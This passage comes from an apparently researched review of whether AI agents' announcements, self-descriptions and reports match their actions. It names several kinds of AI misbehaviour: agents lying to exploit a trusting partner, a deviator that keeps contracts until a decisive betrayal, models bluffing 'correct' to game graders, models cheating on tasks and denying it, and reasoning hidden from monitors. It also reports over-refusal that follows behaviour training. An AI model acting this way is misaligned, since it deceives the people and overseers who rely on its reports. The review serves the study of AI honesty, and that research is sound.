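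*V<sub>i</sub>* − *αV<sub>j</sub>*

where *V<sub>i</sub>* is the agent's own estimated chance of winning, *V<sub>j</sub>* is the deviator's, and *α* is 1. Where Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the agents they were cheating.

The researchers next tuned a deviator to play against six Sanctioning Agents. It kept every contract until the first turn when the immediate gain from breaking one exceeded one threshold and the other players' strength to retaliate fell below another. After that it behaved like a Conditional Deviator. They tried many pairs of thresholds, running over 40,000 games for each, to find the pair with which the deviator won most often.

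The best version honoured 99.8% of its contracts under the peace protocol and 99.7% under the other. In the peace games where it broke a contract, on average it first did so on turn 82 and the game lasted 101 turns. It won 53.1% of those games, though some of that must reflect how strong its position already was when it broke the contract. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents under the peace protocol and 1.0% more often under the other.

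Retaliation plays the role of the bonus *b* here. A deviator stands to lose whatever the other players can still take from it, and this amount shrinks as the game nears its end and rivals weaken. Once the gain from breaking a contract exceeds that loss, the deviator breaks it. GPT-5.6 Sol's habit of paying its caterer until all the food had arrived and then withholding the last payment follows the same logic. A partner that trusted the tuned deviator because of its 99.8% record would be right for most of the game but would be betrayed on the turn that decided it.

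Punishing also lowers the punisher's own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not at one, so agents that keep learning might gradually stop punishing or start deviating themselves. And the punishment has to reach the right player. In the populations that Tirapongprasert and colleagues simulated, deceptive agents died out in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but free-riders kept the benefit in the public goods game.

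### Trust-and-Split

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, studied language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas, including one that requires them to talk. In Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends a message, and then both state how many coins they want. If the requests add up to more than ten, the game divides the coins proportionally. The players see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

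If the players report their hands truthfully and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins, they earn 100 points a round between them, or 50 each on average. If both always ask for ten coins, they get five coins each, which are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, or 27.5 each on average.

When each agent trained against copies of itself to maximize its own reward, play settled at about 27.5. The agents told each other their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. These messages described hands rather than planned moves, so they were not announcements, but the reasoning from the worked example still applies. A lie would have gained nothing, because the other player was going to ask for ten coins whatever it heard.

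The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running with little reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B acted on the messages it received, and after about 50 training steps the Qwen agent began to exploit this, sometimes by lying. For instance, when the Qwen agent held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. A single training run against GPT-5 nano ended in similar exploitation.

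Training for the same goal therefore left messages honest with one partner and produced lies with another. A developer who tested the first agent only against its own copies, where honesty did not lower its reward, could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning does no harm to honesty.

Piche and colleagues restored cooperation without rewarding truthfulness. Let *A<sub>t</sub>* be how much better the agent did from round *t* onwards than in comparable games, and *B<sub>t</sub>* the same for its opponent. Ordinary training reinforces the agent's choices in round *t* in proportion to *A<sub>t</sub>*. Their method, Advantage Alignment, uses

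*A<sub>t</sub>* + *βγB<sub>t</sub>* Σ<sub>*k*<*t*</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*−*k*</sup>*A<sub>k</sub>*

where *β* sets the strength of the added term and *γ*, which is below 1, gives older rounds less weight. If the agent's recent rounds have gone well, the sum is positive, and training reinforces choices that help the opponent. If they have gone badly, it reinforces choices that hurt the opponent. The agent learns to return favours and to retaliate.

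Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points with each other. Against greedy agents, they earned 26.2 and their opponents 30.0, whereas unconditional cooperators earned 17.5 and their opponents 50.6. A new agent that trained against a fixed copy learned to cooperate, since it couldn't gain by exploiting the copy. The researchers also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma without messages, using the same payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 as the worked example. Agents earned 1.0 per round without the added term and 2.96 with it. The method failed in two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs, which still produced greedy agents. Training also requires access to both players' rewards, which two competing companies would be unlikely to share.

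### Firm words and untested threats

Reinforcement learning can also change how committed an agent sounds. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that when small models were trained to bargain, the share of messages with phrases such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable" rose from 3% to 23% in one environment and from 2% to 43% in another. An agent that makes a "final offer" is announcing that it won't improve its terms. A reward for the outcome reinforces the phrase if it gets the other side to concede, whether or not the offer is final. To earn a match bonus, the agent would have to stand by the offer, even if that means losing the deal, or stop using the phrase.

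Threats are harder to check, because nobody finds out whether a threat was sincere unless someone defies it. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, studied agents that set prices for competing firms. A cartel holds together if a firm that undercuts the agreed price can expect its rivals to punish it. To test whether they would, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behavior in the two markets.

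Small models trained against their own copies ignored a 10% price cut. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price kept their own prices high, but they also ignored the cut. Only models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match cuts, and in four of nine runs this made undercutting unprofitable. When paired with their own copies, models trained against the price-copying rival and models trained against the undercutting rival charged the same high prices, so a regulator who looked only at prices could not have told which pair would punish undercutting.

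None of the language models learned on its own to wage the price war that would have deterred the cheater. In each run, the main model tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 chances, and reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does. When the researchers forced a price war in one response in ten, the model learned to wage one. A match reward would probably have the same weakness with promises that are against an agent's interest to keep, because an agent that almost never keeps them gives training very few examples to reinforce.

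Untrained models' statements did not reliably predict whether they would punish other agents. Open-weight pricing agents mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did match price cuts. In a trading market where Qwen3-8B agents could message each other every period, 79% to 84% of the messages proposed acting together, yet no agent responded when another stopped cooperating.

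Customers are better off if a cartel's threats are empty, but an agent could also make an empty threat for a good purpose, such as deterring fraud. If nobody committed fraud, a match check would never count the threat as broken, because there would be no action to compare it with. To reward agents for meaning such threats, a trainer would have to force the condition to come true, as Tran and Yu did.

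## Training statements and behaviour to agree

A developer can repair a mismatch between a statement and an action by changing either one. Suppose a travel-booking agent states, "I never book a non-refundable fare without asking", but books cheap ones without asking. The developer could train the agent to ask every time, or train it to state that it books fares under £30 without asking. Either repair makes the statement true, but asking every time also protects the user's money, while the more candid statement only lets the user decide whether to accept the behaviour.

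The main training experiments mostly concern self-predictions (general self-descriptions like the travel agent's) rather than announcements of a next move to another player. Unlike such an announcement, a self-prediction covers many cases at once, the model usually makes it in a different conversation from the behaviour, and no listener responds with a move.

### Training only the words or only the deeds

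The simplest approach is to train either statements or behaviour and hope that the other follows. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another*, tried this with their Words and Deeds Consistency Test, which has 1,225 pairs of multiple-choice questions. One question in each pair asks for an opinion, a value or a piece of theory, such as whether children should learn to compete or to cooperate. The other describes a situation that calls for acting on it, such as a camp counsellor choosing between a competitive obstacle course and a team challenge. The options in the two questions correspond, so a model that answered at random would match half the time.

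GPT-4 Turbo's words and "deeds" matched in 76% of pairs, the highest rate among twelve models, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's matched in 49%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The "deeds" are also choices between two written options, which is very different from calling a tool.

Xu and colleagues trained models to reverse their original answers to questions about opinions and values. They trained some models only on the word questions and others only on the deed questions. The trained answers changed readily, but answers to the untrained half of each pair changed much less often, and a substantial share of them moved the wrong way. Xu and colleagues suggest that models store the knowledge behind their words separately from the knowledge behind their deeds. A simpler explanation is that the training taught new answers to particular questions without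 teaching a new opinion.

They also conclude that the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant widens the gap between its words and deeds. However, in three of the five models they tested in both forms, words and deeds matched more often in the assistant version. They base their conclusion on a comparison of probabilities, which rates a model as highly consistent if it is undecided on both questions. The raw Llama-2-7B scored 0.96 out of 1 on that measure, although its words and deeds matched in exactly half of the pairs.

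Training on both statements and behaviour worked better. When Xu and colleagues added automatically generated examples that extended each question to new situations, Mistral-7B-Instruct's statements matched its behaviour in 86% of pairs, compared with 71% when they only repeated the questions. The gain was 7 points for ChatGLM3-6B and 10 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Paraphrasing the questions gained only 2 or 3 points.

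*The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar gap between what models say about their personality traits and what they do. Instruction tuning and persona prompts made models' descriptions of their own traits more stable, but did not reliably change how the models behaved.

### One reward with two ways to earn it

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for agreement between what it says it does and what it does. One prompt asks how the model handles a kind of request, such as requests that involve discrimination, and the model answers with a general statement *e*. Another prompt is a concrete request of that kind, and the model's response is the behaviour *b*. The model writes the two answers in separate contexts, so it can't get the reward by describing a response it has just given or by following a rule it has just read. A scoring function *φ*(*e*, *b*) is high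 when the statement correctly predicts the behaviour, and training tries to raise its average.

Because the model writes the two answers separately, the probability of getting a particular pair is *p*(*e*) × *p*(*b*). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the direction in which training adjusts the model splits into two terms:

∇E[*φ*] = E[ (∇ log *p*(*b*) + ∇ log *p*(*e*)) × *φ*(*e*, *b*) ]

The ∇ log *p*(*b*) term makes a behaviour more likely if it agreed with the statement, and the ∇ log *p*(*e*) term does the same for a statement that agreed with the behaviour. A developer can weight them by *λ* and 1 − *λ*, so *λ* = 1 trains only the behaviour, *λ* = 0 trains only the statements, and *λ* = 0.5 trains both. In practice, the model writes several candidate statements or several candidate behaviours, and *φ* compares each with the model's single most likely answer on the other side. Candidates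 that score above their group's average become more likely.

Suppose training can change both a model's statements and its behaviour to make them agree. At the start, the model says in 90% of its answers that it refuses a certain kind of request, but it refuses only 40% of such requests. The chance that a random statement agrees with a random response is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42. Raising the refusal rate by one percentage point increases this chance by 0.8 points, while lowering the rate of stated refusals by one point increases it by only 0.2. Training therefore changes mainly the behaviour, and the model will probably end up refusing.

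If the model had instead claimed to refuse in 60% of its answers and refused 10% of the requests, its behaviour would have been more settled than its statements. Training would probably have led it to comply and admit that it complies. Refusing and saying so would earn the same full reward, but training tends to change whichever of the two, statements or behaviour, was less settled at the start.

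### Stating the bias of a coin

Pres and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they could check the answers exactly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. They used one prompt to ask the model for 100 flips of a given coin and another to ask for a short program that specifies the coin's probability of heads.

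The reward is the logarithm of the probability that a coin with the stated bias would produce the model's own flips. Suppose the model produces 60 heads and 40 tails. The log-likelihoods of two possible statements, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are

0.6: 60 ln 0.6 + 40 ln 0.4 = −67.3

0.7: 60 ln 0.7 + 40 ln 0.3 = −69.6

A stated bias of 0.6 scores about 2.3 nats higher, so it makes these flips nearly ten times as likely. The best statement is always the share of heads in the model's own flips, so the reward never uses the coin's true bias. If the model had learned to flip a coin with the wrong bias, training would teach it to state that wrong bias.

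Under the same formula, a coin that always lands heads, with a stated bias of 1, has a log-likelihood of 0, far above −67.3. If training could change the flips as well as the statements, it could raise the reward by making each coin always land on the same side. Pres and colleagues trained only the statements here and added a penalty to keep the flips as they were.

Before this stage, the model had seen both flips and stated biases for 50 of the coins, and only flips for the other 50. Consistency training used 40 of the coins with only flips. The remaining ten tested whether the skill carried over to coins whose biases the model had never been taught to state.

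R² is 1 for perfect statements, 0 for statements no better than giving the average bias for every coin, and negative for anything worse. On the ten held-out coins, the R² between stated biases and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. An "oracle" model, trained on the true biases of every coin except those ten, reached 0.62, so the method did as well as direct teaching and did not require the true biases.

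An R² of 0.64 still leaves sizeable errors. With true biases evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, the typical error is about 0.15, down from about 0.22 but still larger than the gap between 0.6 and 0.7 in the worked example. The comparison between the method and the oracle also rests on only ten coins and one training run.

### Stating when it refuses

In the second experiment, the statements were rules about refusing requests, and no formula can score such rules. Pres and colleagues sorted user requests into ten categories, such as privacy, and asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe in two or three sentences what it would and would not generate for each. Eight copies of the model then judged whether a response followed the rule. Four had instructions to judge by a moral theory such as utilitarianism, and the other four had instructions to reject one. The reward was their average verdict. Pres and colleagues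 expected judges with opposed views to disagree over a vague rule and agree about a precise one.

The researchers needed such safeguards because early versions of the training pushed the model towards rules like "be safe", which fit almost any response. They also rewarded the model for engaging with requests its rule did not forbid, because otherwise it could be perfectly consistent by saying it would refuse everything and then doing so.

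| Sides trained | Auditor's refusal predictions that came true | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | 15.0% | 1–3% |
| Statements | 92% | below 15% | 3% |
| Both | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

The auditor in the first column of results is another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read a rule and wrote new requests that the rule implied the model being tested would refuse. Before training, the tested model refused 36% of them. After training on statements alone, it refused 92%, and it fulfilled 99% of the requests that the rule implied it would fulfil.

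This is less impressive than it looks, because the auditor wrote its requests from the rule, so a rule that mentions only extreme harms leads to requests that the model refuses anyway. The paper's examples show rules changing in this way. One user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritize. The untrained model wrote the policy, though the jury judged that its rule for requests about human control over AI did not allow this. After training on statements, the model's rule for the same category prohibited instructions for hacking credit cards, descriptions of suicide methods and instructions for physical harm. The model still wrote the policy, and all eight jurors now found it consistent with the rule, despite instructions to reject any rule that addressed a different topic from the request.

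A second test doesn't have this weakness. Gemini wrote 400 borderline requests without seeing the rules, then predicted which ones the model would refuse. The reported scores imply that it was right about 71% of the time when it read the untrained model's rules and about 95% when it read the trained model's. Without any rules, it was right 73% of the time for both models, so the trained model's rules are informative. Much of what they convey is probably that the model will comply with nearly any request short of a serious crime, which an auditor would want to know.

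Training the behaviour had the opposite strengths. The model fulfilled only 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, down from 15.0%. But it also refused a tenth of ordinary harmless requests, a noticeable share, although the paper describes the increase as small. Gemini predicted the model's behaviour slightly less accurately with the model's rules than without any. Pres and colleagues think the model had begun to behave more like a generic cautious assistant, which Gemini could already predict without the rules.

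It isn't clear how much the rules contributed to these safety gains. A comparison model was given no stated rule and was trained on its own judgement of which responses it would endorse. It did slightly better than the behaviour-trained model on the auditor's test. The consistency reward may have worked mostly as another way of having a model grade its own responses.

The jury's scores also rose in two categories that never appeared in training, hate speech and requests from or for vulnerable audiences, whether the researchers trained the model's statements or its behaviour. In the second category, a user writing a story asked for harsh comebacks for a bullied schoolgirl. The untrained model's rule allowed only educational content requested through a verified parent or guardian, but the model supplied the comebacks, and the jury rejected them. After training on statements, the model wrote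 a narrower rule, as it had learned to do in other categories. This rule prohibited child exploitation and sharing sex offenders' addresses, and the jury passed a similar reply.

The method depends heavily on the training requests. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B fulfilled almost all of them from the start, so training rarely tested whether its rules were right about refusals, and its refusal predictions stayed poor.

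### Whether a self-prediction is about the model

A model can predict its own behaviour correctly without any self-knowledge. Almost any chat assistant that predicts it will refuse to give bomb recipes will be right, because almost all of them refuse. Blandfort and Pawar designed their study, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), around this problem.

The researchers tested nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, on nine sets of behavioural tests. In one set, a model answers questions correctly, the user disagrees, and the researchers record how often the model gives in for each of many academic subjects. They then ask the model how often it would give in for each subject, and correlate its predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject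 scores 0.

| Information available | Who makes the prediction, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's results in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's results in other conditions | A different model, about this one | 0.28 |
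| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody is asked | 0.53 |

When the models had only a description, their self-predictions were almost useless, partly because they often predicted that they would never give in. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted a rate of 0% in every subject. Seeing the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The difference is well within the margin of error, so asking the models about agents in general instead of themselves did not measurably lower the correlation.

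The other models' average of 0.35 is a slightly unfair comparison, because averaging several answers removes noise. Blandfort and Pawar also ran a better test using single models, in which each model's predictions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the models had private knowledge of themselves, the first correlation should have been much higher than the second.

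Self-predictions may do poorly on tests of factual knowledge because the models behave so similarly that there is almost nothing private to know. Differences between models account for about 4% of the variation that these tests can reliably measure. On tasks that require an agent to follow a policy, the share is as high as 97%, but self-predictions did poorly there too. They contained a little information that the other models' behaviour lacked (a partial correlation of 0.12), though some of it could come from reading the test items well.

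The frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were no better at describing themselves than the smaller models, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage.

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On tests where a high rate is bad, models that saw only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model that expects a typical agent to misuse a tool 40% of the time might predict 25% for itself. On tests of knowledge, where a high score is good, models predicted higher scores for themselves. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) found a similar gap for altruism. Models claimed to act altruistically 77.5% of the time but did so 65.6% of the time, and three-quarters of them overestimated themselves.

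### Teaching a model about its own behaviour

The obvious remedy is to train a model on records of what it does. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, focusing on a bias in how the models answer yes-or-no questions about their own behaviour. They measured how much more often each model affirmed a behaviour when the affirming answer was "yes" than when it was "no". They then trained each model on its own rates for many kinds of question and had it predict this gap for 40 kinds it had not been trained on.

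The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual gaps. Because training can change behaviour, the trained model's predictions can be compared with its behaviour either before or after training. The last column shows how much the gap itself changed.

| Model | Before training | After, against new behaviour | After, against old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
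| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Three of the four models learned to predict the habit much better, and Qwen somewhat better. But training also changed the models' behaviour, so the records they trained on no longer quite match it. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model's predictions partly describe its old behaviour, and they name Llama as the worst case. Qwen's figures fit this well. Llama's figures, as the paper labels them, suggest the opposite, since its predictions match its new behaviour better than the old behaviour it trained on. Training on statements may have moved the behaviour closer to them. However, the new measurement for Llama used only 100 items, so this needs checking before anyone relies on it.

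The training also brought no general improvement across the nine original sets of tests. The clearest gains were on a test of demographic bias, partly because the models' behaviour became more like that of other models and so easier for anyone to predict.

Another kind of training taught models to predict a feature of their next response to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The other three models showed the same pattern. Announcing a next move is more like predicting one response than describing a tendency. So training models to announce their next moves accurately might be fairly easy, but one shouldn't expect it to make statements like "I never book a non-refundable fare without asking" more accurate.

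### Predicting what a changed prompt would do

Broader training data might produce broader self-knowledge. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes an automated way to collect such data. An investigator model reads many responses by a target model, picks out something odd, and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code containing a function with inputs named "max" and "min". It misstated the range of numbers the function could return in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

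Karvonen and colleagues turned each such experiment into a yes-or-no question for the target model. The model is given its original conversation and predicts whether a given edit would change how often it behaves in that way. The correct answer comes from rerunning the edited prompt, so it doesn't depend on the investigator's explanation. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000.

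They then tested both models on a task the training did not target. Each prompt contained a hint, such as a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a dispute, or a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. The model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. Half of the correct answers were yes, so the reported error rates translate directly into accuracy. The last column shows results for Claude Opus 4.8, an outsider that read the same conversations.

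| Model and kind of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam answer | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam answer | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Every row improved, so the training generalized more broadly than earlier training of this kind, which had mostly carried over only from one type of hint or set of questions to another. The improvements vary a lot in size. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change in almost every case. The larger model predicted almost no changes, and still predicted too few after training. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this model ranked the cases better than its yes-or-no answers suggest, so a different cut-off would have raised its accuracy.

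The training also carried over to new investigations, including ones based on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool that had supplied none of the training data. In those investigations, both models ranked the edits about as well as Opus did.

A further experiment tested whether the models were drawing on private knowledge of themselves. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on the same data about Qwen, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The result was the same with the roles reversed. The models apparently learned how a particular model behaves from the training data, rather than relying on private self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues note that an earlier study found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a narrower task, so the matter isn't settled.

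Someone who only wants accurate predictions has little reason to care where the knowledge comes from. The shifting behaviour that troubled Blandfort and Pawar is a more practical problem, but Karvonen and colleagues found a promising fix. They penalised changes to the model's ordinary responses, using only 1% of the training samples. Qwen3-8B's behaviour then stayed almost the same, and its predictions were no worse. A developer could add such training at the end without disturbing the results of earlier training.

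Training the models to explain their behaviour in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict what the target would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations included specific, confident claims that were often false.

### Announcements to someone else

Some training comes closer to announcements of a next move. Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, trained a model to control a robot arm that pushes objects around a board. Given a camera image and a long-term goal, the model produces codes for the arm's movement and a sentence describing its immediate next step, which a person nearby could read to know what to expect.

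The model learned to write sentences and choose movements by imitating recorded demonstrations with captions. Training compared each sentence with the caption and each movement with the recorded movement, but never compared the sentence with the movement. The two should agree if the model imitates both well, but it imitated the movements poorly. Its movements scored 0.01 when it wrote the sentence first and 0.04 when it chose the movement first, on a scale where 1 means the same direction as the demonstration and 0 means no relation. The sentences were often sensible, but these scores don't measure whether the sentences described what the arm then did.

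Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero is a better example because its messages went to other players. In Self-CTRL's terms, Meta trained only the statements, to fit the moves Cicero's planning algorithm chose.

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trains an agent with rewards for working out hidden roles from the conversation and for changing what other players believe or decide. Neither reward depends on whether the agent does what it announced.

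The two terms of Self-CTRL could be applied to a game like the Diner's Dilemma, where GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Training only the announcements would teach the agents to announce the expensive dish, so the other diners would be better informed. Training only the orders would teach them to order the cheap dish, which would leave the other diners better off. Unlike a refusal rule, an announcement also changes what the listeners do, so the payoffs would shift during training. An agent also normally sees its announcement when it acts, so the experimenter would have to decide whether to keep the two contexts separate, as Pres and colleagues did, or let the agent read its announcement before ordering.

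## Whether consistency training leads to truthful reports about the world and about goals

A developer who trains an agent to do what it announces may be hoping for more than reliable announcements. The agent might also start telling the truth about what it has found and what it is trying to achieve. That would be transfer, an effect of training on cases of a different kind from those trained on. The argument for it needs four premises:

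1. The training makes the agent's announcements accurate.
2. It does so by teaching the agent to report what it actually intends.
3. The agent uses the same capacity when it reports facts and goals.
4. The agent has no stronger incentive to mislead in those reports than it had in its announcements.

A developer who thinks each of the four premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. Transfer could still happen if a premise is false, but this argument would then give no reason to expect it.

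The premise that training makes announcements accurate is the best supported of the four. A large enough bonus for consistency outweighs the gain from breaking a promise, at least when the announcement names a definite action. Self-CTRL also made a model's stated rules about refusals much better predictors of what it refused.

### Accurate announcements without an intention behind them

Suppose two agents must each choose between a train and a coach. The first decides before it writes anything, choosing the train 70% of the time, and then announces its choice. The second decides nothing in advance. It writes "I'm going to take the train" 70% of the time because that is a likely sentence, then reads the sentence and follows it as it would a user's instruction. Both agents have a match rate of 1, and each agent's announcements carry 0.88 bits of information about its actions, so no comparison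 of announcements with actions can tell the two agents apart.

A user who only wants to know which station to go to can rely on either agent. But the agent that follows its own sentence has learned to follow text, which doesn't help it report accurately what was in the timetable.

An agent can also predict its own behavior accurately because it knows how agents usually behave. Models' general self-predictions seem to work this way, since Blandfort and Pawar found them no better than the same models' answers about AI agents in general.

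An experimenter could test whether an agent had already decided by copying the conversation just before the announcement and having each copy act immediately, without announcing anything. If half the copies take the train and half the coach, the agent had no settled decision to report. If they all take the train, the experimenter can go back to the original, change "train" to "coach" in the announcement, and let the agent continue. If the agent now takes the coach, it is following its text, but it might still have decided on the train earlier and switched to honour what looks like its own promise.

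Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every situation that the training covers. If training in such an environment could produce any agent that does well in those situations, it could produce one with the wrong goal, and nobody would notice until the situation changed. "Report what I intend" and "do what I last wrote" are two such goals if the agent is rewarded only for matching its action to its report. They require different behaviour when the agent has to report something other than its next action.

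### Facts and goals

An agent can make an announcement true by acting on it, but it can't make a report about the world true that way. If consistency training taught it to change its actions to fit its announcements, it learned a method that won't correct a false report.

An agent that learned to change its announcements to fit its actions, rather than the reverse, is more likely to also report honestly on the world and its goals, because it has practised making its statements accurate. But developers can check an announcement against the log, while they often can't check what the agent says about the world or its goals. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a weather reporter. Its developers train it to answer questions about rainfall, temperature and wind, which they can measure, and hope that it will also answer honestly about sunshine, which they can't.

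They separate two standards. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it gives the value that the agent itself considers most probable. A capable enough agent with enough information has true best guesses, so its honest answers are also truthful, and rewarding true answers looks like a way to train honesty. But an agent could earn the same rewards by giving whatever answer the evaluator would accept. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this:

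- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that has no preference among capable agents may produce the one that simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training and the agent can learn their pattern, every agent that is fully capable at earning the reward will simulate the evaluator.

The first result shows only what may happen. Real training is more likely to produce some agents than others that earn the same reward, since some behaviours are simpler or closer to what the model already does. The theorem rules out a guarantee that honesty will transfer, but only experiments can show how often it would.

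Sincerity would not guarantee true reports either, since an agent can sincerely state a false belief that it never checked. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses an argument by Evans and colleagues that training for honesty alone risks such negligent falsehoods, as well as "strategic delusion", where a system ends up believing what it would be convenient to say. The paper replies that these risks come from defining honesty too simply, as saying what one believes, and that a proper standard demands more. An agent can match its words to its actions without caring about evidence or believing what it says.

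Suppose a coding agent writes, "I'm going to run the tests, then write you a summary." Three of the forty tests fail, but its summary says that all forty passed. The agent took both of the actions it announced, so its match rate is 1, but the user releases broken software. Such false reports are plausible. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber-security tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

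Goals are harder to check than facts because no single action proves what an agent is aiming for. Suppose a travel agent has been set up to favour American Airlines even when other flights are far cheaper. It writes "I'm going to search for flights to Denver", searches, writes "I'm going to book the 8:15 with American", and books it. Both announcements are true, so a check that compares announcements with actions would pass this agent however many trips it booked. Its goal shows only in the pattern across many bookings, and even that could have an innocent explanation, such as a corporate discount or a preference for morning departures.

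Reading the agent's reasoning could reveal the purpose. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that this check is becoming weaker, because newer models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

### The incentive to mislead

In the worked example with a match bonus, honesty was the better strategy if *qb* exceeded the gain from lying, where *b* is the bonus and *q* is the chance that the checker catches a mismatch. *q* can be close to 1 when an announcement names a definite move, but it may be close to zero for a question about goals, because the checker has no log entry to compare with the answer. Even a very large bonus might then not make honesty the better strategy. The gain from lying about goals may also be larger, since an agent pursuing something its developer would object to could lose all chance of achieving it by admitting it,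 whereas breaking a promise in one round of a game gains the agent only a few points.

Training can also reward false factual reports, and the developer may have created that reward by accident. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied how this happens when models train on tasks that a program grades. Their example is a model that decides whether code is correct. If the model answers "buggy" and supplies an input on which the code fails, a program can confirm the bug by running the code on that input. No test can confirm the answer "correct", because tests can only show that code is wrong. If training rewards every "correct" answer that the tests don't refute, it therefore rewards the model for calling buggy code correct whenever the tests miss the bug.

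On such a program, "correct" is a bluff that earns a payment *b* for certain. Looking for a failing input earns *r* if it works, which happens with probability *p*. The bluff pays better when

*pr* < *b*, that is, when *pr*/*b* < 1

If the model finds a working input 70% of the time and *r* is 1, trying is worth 0.7 on average. When *b* is 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the model does better by trying. When *b* is 0.8, the ratio is 0.875 and the model does better by bluffing, even though it can find most of the bugs.

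Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with small models (1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters) in seven conditions, covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. In the mathematics condition, "I don't know" was the answer with a guaranteed reward. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving an honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant held-out items. Many runs with a ratio below 1 collapsed, but none with a ratio above 1 did. On one set of logic puzzles, training at a ratio of 0.80 reduced a model's honesty from 99% to 3% or less.

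Runs slightly below 1 could recover, because a reward that checks each attempt also makes the model better at the task, which raises *p*. To test this explanation, the researchers trained other copies with rewards given at random, at the starting model's success rate. Among nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the checked runs stayed honest or recovered, two had no clear outcome and two collapsed, while all nine randomly rewarded runs collapsed.

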